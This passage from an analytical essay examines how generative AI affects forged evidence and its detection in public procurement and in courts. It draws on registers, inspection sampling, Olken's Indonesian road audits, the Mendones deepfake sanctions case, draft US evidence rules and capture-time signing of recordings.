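Before signing, the buyer wants proof that the firm has paid its taxes, holds the right licences and has insurance. An image generator can imitate any of these certificates, but each is only a copy of a record at the tax office, the licensing authority or the insurer. A buyer who checks the record directly doesn't need the copy. The European Union's 2014 procurement directive already exempts bidders from sending documents that the buyer can obtain free from a national database.

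Competitors can also use registers to check a rival's bid. Maintaining roads produces waste, and one consortium in the Małopolska case complained that a rival was not listed in Poland's waste register with the permissions the contract required. The chamber dismissed the complaint, so it does not show that the rival made a false claim. But a forged permit would not have helped the rival, because it would not have changed the register.

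Registers also have weaknesses. A link printed on a forged certificate can lead to a forged website, so the buyer has to find the register independently. An insurer can confirm that a policy exists today, but the firm may stop paying for it next month. Many competing companies issue private quality certificates, so the buyer also has to check that the issuer is recognised.

Company accounts are harder to verify because a firm's own auditor holds the original. The Department of Veterans Affairs sought about $1.84 million from Venergy, an American contractor, in a dispute over a late project. Venergy produced audited accounts that the department's expert struggled to reconcile with earlier information. The department alleged that someone at Venergy had hidden lists of contracts and earnings behind electronic white boxes, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify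 payment dispute financial documents* (2026). Hiding text this way doesn't require AI, despite the article's headline. The mismatch with older records raised the suspicion, as it did for the loan reviewers in the trial by Ren and colleagues.

Strict paperwork rules also hurt firms that have forged nothing. In June 2026 the GAO, which also rules on complaints about federal contracts, upheld the exclusion of a Puerto Rican firm from a cleaning contract worth up to $50 million because it had left out a required certification through a clerical error (Bloomberg Government's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026)). In Poland, the appeal chamber excluded a consortium from a railway contract worth billions of zloty because one member, Mirbud, had not disclosed an environmental fine of 15,000 zloty. Mirbud objected that it had published the fine in its accounts (Warsaw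 Business Journal's *Mirbud goes to court after KIO judgement and dispute over rail tender*). A buyer that looked up fines with the authorities that impose them would not need the bidder's disclosure.

### Photographs of finished work

A contractor that has filled a pothole can send the council a photo as proof. Software can now fake that photo, but anyone can still inspect the road. OECD's *Landlord Uses AI-Generated Image to Fake Smoke Detector, Endangering Tenants* (2026) describes a similar case outside procurement, in which a landlord in Leeds, England, used an AI-generated image as proof of smoke detectors that did not exist. Council inspectors discovered the deception, and a court convicted and fined the landlord.

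The facts are less clear in Khandwa, a district in Madhya Pradesh, India, that won a national water-conservation award of 20 million rupees (a little over $200,000) in November 2025. The newspaper Dainik Bhaskar reported that the district's pictures carried AI watermarks, according to ThePrint's *Madhya Pradesh IAS officers deny using AI-generated images*. A leader of the opposition Congress party then accused officials of using AI to make two-foot pits look like wells.

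District officials said they had found 21 AI-made images, but that these were on Catch the Rain, a separate public website with no bearing on the award (Deccan Herald's *MP*). The water ministry also rejected the accusation and said the two websites were separate (News On AIR's *Jal Shakti Ministry rejects social media allegations claiming misuse of images*, 2025). The AI images existed, but the reports do not establish that they helped the district win. It is also unclear how the images got onto the website. One official suggested at a press conference that somebody had uploaded them maliciously, and told ThePrint that the website used many pictures purely as illustrations.

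Khandwa had reported 129,046 structures, such as recharge pits. The ministry says it physically verifies at least 1 percent of the works in the programme and checks the rest from a desk. A 1 percent check hardly deters someone who invents a single pit, but it can expose a district that invents many. If 21 of Khandwa's entries were false, inspectors choosing at random would miss them all about 81 percent of the time. If 1,000 were false, the chance would be less than 1 in 20,000.

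That protection depends on honest inspectors, and on inspections keeping up with the reports. In July 2026 India's Press Information Bureau announced that the programme had received reports of more than 15 million structures, about 50% above the target, and that physical verification was still under way. In November a central team began visiting three cities in Madhya Pradesh to assess their claims for the next awards (Nai Dunia, *National Water Awards*, 2026).

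### Core samples from Indonesian roads

The best evidence on what inspection achieves comes from village roads in Java. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2006) studied 608 villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers, without contractors, and had to account for all the money. Anyone who stole some therefore had to report more materials or wages than the road had used.

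Engineers then dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in the road and calculated the volume of each layer. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers about prices, and workers about their pay. Some sand blows away even when nobody steals, so Olken also built four short test roads from measured loads and had engineers dig the same holes in them to estimate normal losses.

Olken defined missing spending as the logarithm of the reported amount minus the logarithm of the engineers' estimate. If a village reported 100 rupiah and the engineers could account for 76, about 27 percent was missing by this measure.

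Each project normally had a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Nearly half the villages, in randomly chosen areas, learned before building began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. Missing spending averaged 19.2 percent in these villages and 27.7 percent in the others. In most of Olken's estimates the reduction was about 8 percentage points, although one estimate for the road alone was 4.8. The entire reduction came from quantities, because reported prices were accurate even without the threat of an audit. This is probably because the price of sand is easy to check, while the amount under the gravel is hard to see.

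An audit cost about $500 and added materials and labour worth $1,165 to the average road. After all costs and transfers, the village was $245 better off per audit, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, partly because the auditors mostly found faults of procedure, which rarely support a prosecution. They found something wrong in 90 percent of villages. In 38 percent the team had not followed the tendering rules, and in 17 percent receipts were incomplete. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose, and Olken estimated that audits cut missing spending to about 6 percent in their villages. Some of the benefit to officials also came as jobs for family. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage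 points more likely to get paid work on the road, possibly because the auditors did not check who worked there.

Generative AI would weaken the part of the audit that relied on paperwork, because a team without receipts could now forge them, leaving the auditors with less to object to. Digging holes in the road to inspect it would be as reliable as before.

Olken also tested monitoring by the villagers. Staff distributed 300 or 500 invitations per village to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in some villages they attached an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but missing spending hardly fell on average. The invitations reduced missing wages, since workers notice when they are underpaid, but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the projects' cost. The comment forms helped only where schools distributed them, which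 kept village officials from controlling who received them.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and reached a more favourable conclusion: the villagers' participation substantially reduced missing spending where no audit was due, though the effect disappeared where one was. People may leave the checking to auditors once they know that auditors are coming. The reanalysis suggests that inviting the public is a reasonable substitute where a buyer can't afford audits, but adds little where an audit is already planned.

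### Paying for measured results

Drilling into an £80 pothole repair to test it is not worthwhile, but a council can inspect a sample of repairs and adjust the whole bill. Suppose a contractor bills for 1,000 repairs at £80 each, and the council visits 50, chosen at random, at £20 a visit. If five are missing or have failed, the council deducts 10 percent of the bill. The inspections cost £1,000 and the deduction saves £8,000.

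Each invented repair then adds as much to the expected deduction as to the bill, so the contractor gains nothing from it on average, even without a penalty. A contractor whose repairs are all sound always receives the full amount. This works because one firm submits many claims, so an online shop can't do the same with buyers who each send one photograph.

Inspection also catches bad work that a genuine photograph would not show. In Cambridgeshire, England, the council found pothole repairs failing 14 days after the contractor finished them, under a contract worth £51 million (GB News' *Local council admits 'the photo says it all'*). A photograph taken when the work was finished might have shown a good repair.

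Since February 2026 the same council has had a contract for cameras on its own inspection vehicles. AI looks for defects in the footage, and officers review it. The contract costs £102,916 for just over two years, according to Highways Magazine's *Cambridgeshire deploys AI inspections regime*. The council uses the data to plan investment, but the recordings could also show whether a hole that a contractor reported as filled is still open.

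When the finished work is itself a document, the buyer can't check it by drilling or filming. In August 2026 the mayor of the Hungarian city of Győr accused a former councillor of receiving 13 million forints (a little over €30,000) of public money for a 37-page document that AI had allegedly written (OECD's *Hungarian Official Accused of Using AI-Generated Document for Public Fund Fraud* (2026)). If the accusation is true, AI was used to produce the work itself with little effort, not to forge proof of it. The buyer can only protect itself by judging whether the document is useful before paying.

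### Exclusion, rivals and collusion

Bidders who hope for more public work have much to lose if they are caught forging evidence. Suppose a firm wins about one contract a year and earns €100,000 on each. Exclusion for three years would cost it €300,000. If a forged reference raised its chance of winning the next contract by 30 percentage points, the forgery would be worth €30,000. Even if forging were free, the firm would lose money on average once the risk of getting caught passed about 9 percent.

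Shared lists extend the penalty beyond one buyer. American federal agencies must check a list of excluded firms before awarding a contract, and Britain's Procurement Act 2023 created a central list. The threat is weak for a firm that expects no more public work, or whose owner can start a new one under another name. Exclusion also requires good grounds. In September 2025 Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza (2025) ruled that Poland's state water agency had wrongly treated the engineering firm Sweco Polska as liable to exclusion.

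In the United States, the Administrative False Claims Act provides a cheaper way to pursue small false claims than a full court case. It lets boards that already settle contract disputes hear some fraud allegations against contractors. One of them, the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, issued its rules for these cases in January 2026 (Fox Rothschild's *The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals Issues New Rules of Procedure* (2026)).

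Losing bidders increase the risk of getting caught, and they pay for their own challenges. Mika paid a fee of 15,000 zloty and 3,600 zloty for its representative to challenge a contract worth 15.5 million, and the chamber ordered the authority to repay 16,275 zloty of that. The same ruling settled seven appeals by competing firms. This makes enforcement congestion less likely, because every tender has losing bidders with a reason to check the winning bid. But they can check only the documents they can see, and in four of the lots the chamber had to order the authority to disclose price explanations or attachments that it had kept secret.

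Bidders who cheat have a reason not to challenge their rivals. At another consortium's request, the chamber that excluded Exdrog also ordered the authority, in the same ruling, to have Mika explain its price. The order was not a finding of wrongdoing by Mika, but a firm with forged references would hesitate to invite such scrutiny.

This silence could produce a tipping point. In the example above, suppose the firm has three rivals, each honest rival has a 10 percent chance of exposing a forgery, and cheats never report anyone. A forger's risk of exposure is 27 percent with three honest rivals and 10 percent with one, either of which is enough to deter forgery, but zero with none. So there are two equilibria, one in which no firm forges and another in which all four do. The second would collapse if a single honest competitor joined the bidding, so buyers have good reason to attract newcomers.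 A small, settled group of bidders has the most to lose from exclusion, but it can also agree most easily to stay silent.

When fraudsters collude with the people who approve payments, the quality of the forgery hardly matters, so an image generator would help them little. *False invoicing and gifts conceal corrupt road maintenance scheme*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, describes a contract manager at a road maintenance company who worked with a director of one of its suppliers to submit 36 false invoices worth NZ$631,460 to the company.

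If inspectors also take bribes, more inspections may only mean that more people share the money. Olken notes a theory in which corruption can then settle at several different levels. In Java, the auditors' ratings broadly agreed with the independent engineers' measurements, so bribery had not made the auditors' reports worthless.

The recent cases show how forgery happens and who noticed it, but not whether it is spreading. None comes with a yearly count of forged bids, false certificates or invented work comparable to the insurers' totals or the DWP's estimates for benefits. Complaints by rivals would be a poor substitute, because they would fall if more rivals were cheating too. A reliable count would need random checks, as with benefits.

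## Courts and disputed recordings

In a lawsuit, the opposing side has the most to lose from false evidence, so it has a strong reason to challenge it and legal powers to help. This makes forgery riskier in a contested trial than in a claim for a refund or a benefit. But many defendants never answer the claim against them, and judges grant some urgent orders before hearing from the other side.

### How courts test an exhibit

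Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents and recordings from the other, a process called disclosure or discovery. A party who doubts a video can ask for the original file, ask to examine the phone that recorded it, and question the phone's owner under oath. Knowingly lying under oath about something that matters to the case is perjury, a crime.

The party offering a recording must also authenticate it by giving the court reason to believe that it is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in American federal courts, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the recording genuine, even if the judge is not convinced. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice is usually enough. Jurors then hear both sides and decide how much to believe.

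### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

Ariel and Maridol Mendones sued the property company Cushman & Wakefield and others in a California housing dispute. They had no lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial that a court can give when the important facts are not in dispute. Their evidence for the motion was videos, photographs and screenshots of messages, which they presented as witness testimony or admissions, according to the law firm DDG. Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* lists nine of their exhibits that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected were AI-generated or altered.

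Two of the videos appeared to show a witness, Geri Haas. The judge compared them with a third video of Haas that seemed to record a real conversation. The accent, rhythm, word choice and gestures were very different. In the two suspect videos, the speaker talked in a monotone and the mouth movements did not match the words. EDRM, an organisation for electronic evidence specialists, adds that the picture looped. In an image supposedly from a home security camera, a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background.

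The plaintiffs' explanations made matters worse. At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or could not be contacted. In July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to give written answers to questions about the exhibits. Mendones then tried to blame Haas for one video, with an explanation that depended on AI features found only on recent iPhones. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that the file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus, which was far too old to have those features.

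On 9 September 2025 the judge dismissed the whole case and barred the plaintiffs from refiling it, a penalty called a terminating sanction. Like the British insurance rule on fraudulent claims, this penalty is harshest for someone who adds a forged exhibit to a good case.

The ruling shows that a judge can catch a bad fake. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the federal judiciary's evidence committee, wrote in notes for U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) that the fake was one of the worst deepfakes ever. Judge Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits but lacked the time, money or expertise to examine them.

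### An innocent person indicted in Texas

In a federal case in Texas, a grand jury indicted an innocent person after an informant gave the government false audiovisual material. A grand jury hears only the prosecutor's side, so the accused had no chance to challenge the material at that stage. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case but gave no reason in the public record. The falsehood became public only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

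Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, notes that nobody has established whether generative AI produced the material, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed it. The case is therefore better evidence of how far an exhibit can get without being tested than of what AI has changed.

### The number of false exhibits

No court system appears to publish a count of fabricated exhibits. Erica Yew, a judge in Santa Clara County, California, told NBC News that she knew of no place for courts to record them and thought they were much more common than publicly reported.

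The closest thing to a count of deepfake challenges is a survey that the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, sent to federal trial and bankruptcy judges in January 2026. Of the 931 who replied, 15 said that a party had challenged a picture, video or audio recording as a deepfake in 2024 or 2025. Ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

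A challenge to a recording does not prove that it was forged. The researchers could trace only four of the judges' cases, and one of these involved a zoomed-in copy of a genuine clip. The survey also misses fakes that nobody questioned, and 55 percent of the judges did not reply. It leaves out state courts, which handle most family, tenancy and debt cases. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who described family cases as a hotbed of fabricated images.

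Reports of invented case citations are much more common, but they concern a different problem. They usually arise when a lawyer or an unrepresented party asks a chatbot to draft an argument and fails to check the precedents it cites. *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (Maatman, Noelle and Underwood, 2026) reports that in *Buchanan v. Vuori*, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered a lawyer to pay $250 for this, struck out the motion and referred the lawyer to the court's conduct committee. A deliberate cheat would gain little from an invented precedent, because the other side can look it up and find nothing. Nobody can look up a private phone call, so a rise in false citations doesn't indicate a rise in forged evidence.

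### Rules in draft

The evidence committee has drafted two rules about AI, and only one concerns forgery. The other, Rule 707, would cover material acknowledged to be machine-generated, such as a program's opinion that two works of art are similar. A party offering such material without an expert would have to show that it meets the reliability standard for expert testimony.

The committee invited comments on Rule 707 from August 2025 to February 2026. The Justice Department objected that nobody had shown a need for it and that it would make trials more expensive. Supporters such as the American Civil Liberties Union replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May but did not send it forward, and its parent committee agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine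 Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

Draft Rule 901(c) deals with suspected fakes in two steps. First, the party who calls an item fake must offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated at least part of it. If that party succeeds, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. In 2025 the committee decided to keep the draft ready without publishing it, so that it could act quickly if problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*.

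The committee took up the question again in Boston on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) contrasted these warnings with the small number of challenges that judges had reported. The committee has not approved the latest draft of Rule 901(c). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules.

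A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. The law makes a lawyer liable for failing to check a client's suspicious video, but it would not have affected the Mendones plaintiffs, who represented themselves. New York, California and Texas have also been considering the problem.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published updated guidance on AI and digital evidence in October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidance explains how existing law applies and does not bind courts.

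The civil courts of England and Wales treat a disclosed document, including a recording, as genuine unless the other party gives notice that it must be proved at trial. In 2025 the British government asked for views on a related presumption in criminal courts, that computers work properly. That review was about faulty software, and changing the presumption would do little to stop people from forging recordings on working computers.

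### Whether courts need a new rule

Ed Cheng, an American law professor, argues that the existing rules are enough. Courts trusted recordings because they were hard to fake. If that changes, Cheng expects jurors to trust recordings less and rely more on the witness who presents them, as they already do with other kinds of evidence. Capra replies that many jurors could be fooled before they adjust. Treating every recording with the same suspicion would also fail to separate genuine ones from fakes.

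Their disagreement is partly about who should decide. Suppose a judge hears both sides and thinks a recording is 40 percent likely to be genuine. The present rule still lets the jury hear it if reasonable people could believe it is genuine, while Rule 901(c) would have the judge exclude it. The higher standard would have mattered in *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 dispute in Virginia over a settlement agreement. One party said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake, and the court accepted the recording after hearing from someone who knew the speaker's voice. Capra objects that a good voice clone could fool such a witness.

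The new rule would make little difference to very bad or very good fakes. Judge Kolakowski needed no special rule for a bad one, and a perfect forgery may leave the opponent with too little evidence to pass the first step. Capra has proposed a list of facts that could be enough to pass it, including odd metadata, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight items concern what a person can see or hear in the recording.

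A party challenging a recording needs access to the device more than skill at spotting fakes. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner quoted in the agenda book, recommends examining the phone itself, where a genuine photo sits among thousands of others and the system has recorded which app made it. A screenshot of a threatening message with no match in the phone's message database is probably false. Parties can already request such an examination through disclosure, but someone has to pay for it.

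Judges are divided over whether to amend the rules. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that 55 percent of judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge wanted amendments, compared with 5 of the 15 who had faced one. Fifteen judges are too few to settle the question. Their experience suggests that the challenges so far have been manageable, but it provides little evidence about forgeries that nobody challenged.

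### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

Once people know that recordings are easy to fake, anyone caught on a genuine one can claim it was forged. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Denying a recording has always been easy because it needs no software, but denials become more believable when people think forgery is common. Other people's forgeries can therefore help a liar who has forged nothing, much as AI-written proposals led employers on Freelancer.com to discount genuine ones.

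Several American rulings from early 2026 involve parties who denied that recordings were authentic. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who sued over a clash with casino security said that police and casino footage contained words he had never spoken, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. A police administrator and a forensic analyst for the casino company vouched for the footage, and the judge watched it and found no sign of alteration. The accusation took the man little effort, but the company had to produce an expert's report to answer it.

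In Iowa, a man accused of sexual abuse argued that a video of the act might be a deepfake. An appeals court upheld the use of the video because he had no evidence for this, though his side had been free to tell the jury that it was fake. A federal judge in California likewise refused to let a defendant inspect the equipment used to make wiretap recordings but allowed him to argue to the jury that the recordings were fabricated.

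A criminal jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, so an unsupported denial only has to sound possible. Judges can limit such arguments. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration showing how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Mitchell writes in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that professional rules already forbid lawyers from raising defences without a factual basis, and that judges can hold hearings on authenticity before trial.

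Courts take different approaches. According to Capra, New York's highest court departed from the Iowa approach in *M.S.* One objection to the ruling, reproduced in the agenda book, is that a party could now merely suggest that a recording is a deepfake and leave the other side to disprove it. The Canadian guidance treats forged evidence and false denials of real evidence as separate risks and asks judges to decide based on the rest of the evidence. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes an Ontario court that accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated camera footage.

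### Signing recordings at capture

A camera can protect genuine recordings against false claims of forgery by signing them. It attaches a cryptographic record of the device and the time. Software can later use this record to check whether the file has changed. Several camera makers have adopted a common standard for these signatures, but most photographs that reach a court have none.

Signing also affects the recordings that lack a signature. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model how far a voter should trust an unsigned political recording that has passed a detector. Keep s, t and w from the insurance example (the shares of fakes, of fakes caught and of genuine items wrongly flagged), and let m be the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature. The probability that the unsigned recording is genuine is then

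(1 − s)(1 − m)(1 − w) / [(1 − s)(1 − m)(1 − w) + s(1 − t)].

If 300 of 1,000 recordings are fake, a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings will pass 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes. A recording that passes is then 96 percent likely to be genuine. If 90 percent of the genuine recordings are signed and none of the fakes are, only 70 genuine recordings are unsigned. About 66 of them pass, along with the same 30 fakes, so an unsigned recording that passes is only 69 percent likely to be genuine.

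The table shows the formula's results for other cases, always with w at 5 percent. The last three columns give the probability that an unsigned recording is genuine, given that it passes the detector.

| Fakes among all recordings | Fakes the detector catches | No genuine recordings signed | Half signed | 90% signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
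| 30% | 90% | 96% | 92% | 69% |
| 30% | 70% | 88% | 79% | 42% |

Trust in unsigned recordings falls mostly after signing becomes common. With 30 percent fakes and the better detector, signing the first half of genuine recordings lowers trust in unsigned ones by only 4 points, so people have little reason at first to get a signing camera. Signing the next 40 percent lowers it by another 23 points. Adoption could therefore start slowly and then speed up, as each new user of signatures makes unsigned recordings a little less trusted.

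The model assumes that nobody can forge a signature, that people update their beliefs correctly and that the share of fakes stays the same whatever people do. Darapaneni and colleagues doubt that people update correctly, because studies suggest that fabricated content persuades few voters. They also note that anyone can remove a signature and that messaging services such as WhatsApp strip metadata by default, so a genuine recording can easily arrive unsigned.

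The model describes political recordings, not court exhibits, so applying it to courts requires more care. If only 1 percent of exhibits are fake, an unsigned one is 97 percent likely to be genuine, even when most others are signed and the detector is weak. A court also has other evidence. Independent testimony that is ten times as likely if the recording is genuine as if it is fake would raise the 69 percent in the example back to 96 percent.

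If a tenant's phone cannot sign files, the missing signature is not evidence of dishonesty, and the right figure in the example is 96 percent, not 69. A judge who applied the lower figure to everyone would penalise people with old phones. A signed recording can still mislead, because people can stage a scene.

### Cases nobody defends

Disclosure, expert examination and cross-examination protect a court only when an opponent uses them, and most people sued for debt do not. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research organisation, reported in 2020 that over the previous decade, in the places that had data, collectors had won more than 70 percent of debt collection suits by default, meaning that the other side did not respond. Fewer than 10 percent of defendants had a lawyer.

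Companies were taking advantage of unchallenged evidence well before generative AI. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, acted against the two largest American debt buyers for suing people with sworn statements that staff had signed without properly checking the records. The paperwork took little effort to prepare because hardly any defendant challenged it.

The inequality from the dinner example shows how much more profitable forgery becomes when defendants don't respond. Suppose a false exhibit is free to make and wins a $3,000 judgment, while exposure costs the forger $5,000. Forgery pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 37.5 percent. In a well-funded trial where the opponent has an even chance of exposing the fake, the forger loses $1,000 on average. In a debt court where three defendants in ten respond and one in five of those exposes the fake,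 the chance of exposure is 6 percent and the forger gains $2,520 on average. Deterring forgery there by punishment alone would require a penalty of at least $47,000.

Judges also decide some cases before the other side can respond. A person who fears violence can ask for a temporary protective order because waiting for a full hearing might be dangerous. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, pointed out that a spouse could clone a partner's voice with cheap software and bring a threatening message to court. Schlegel said of the judge who heard it, "They will sign every single time." Requiring stronger proof would stop some of these lies but leave some people in danger without protection. Judges could instead grant the order quickly, then ask the phone company before the full hearing whether the call took place.

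Enforcement congestion seems unlikely to cause tipping in well-funded trials, because every new case brings an opponent with money to check the evidence. It also seems unlikely to do so in debt courts, where most defendants already don't respond. If more people concluded that defending themselves was pointless and the share responding fell from 30 to 20 percent, the forger's average gain would rise only from $2,520 to $2,680. A debt court could still see a sudden rise in false exhibits if one company that files thousands of suits began to forge them, but that rise would come from one filer's decision rather than from cheating that encourages more cheating.

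Such feedback is more plausible in family courts. Both parents usually take part, few can pay for a forensic examination, and a parent who expects forged messages from the other may feel justified in forging some too. But that reaction stays within one couple. It could change a whole court only if lawyers, support groups or online forums spread the method or the belief that everybody does it, as loan applicants' friends and relief groups did. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, and the federal survey could not show it.

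Courts could find out how often evidence is forged by checking a random sample of undefended cases every year, as the Department for Work and Pensions does with benefit claims. In a debt case, an investigator would ask the original lender for the account record instead of examining the collector's copy.
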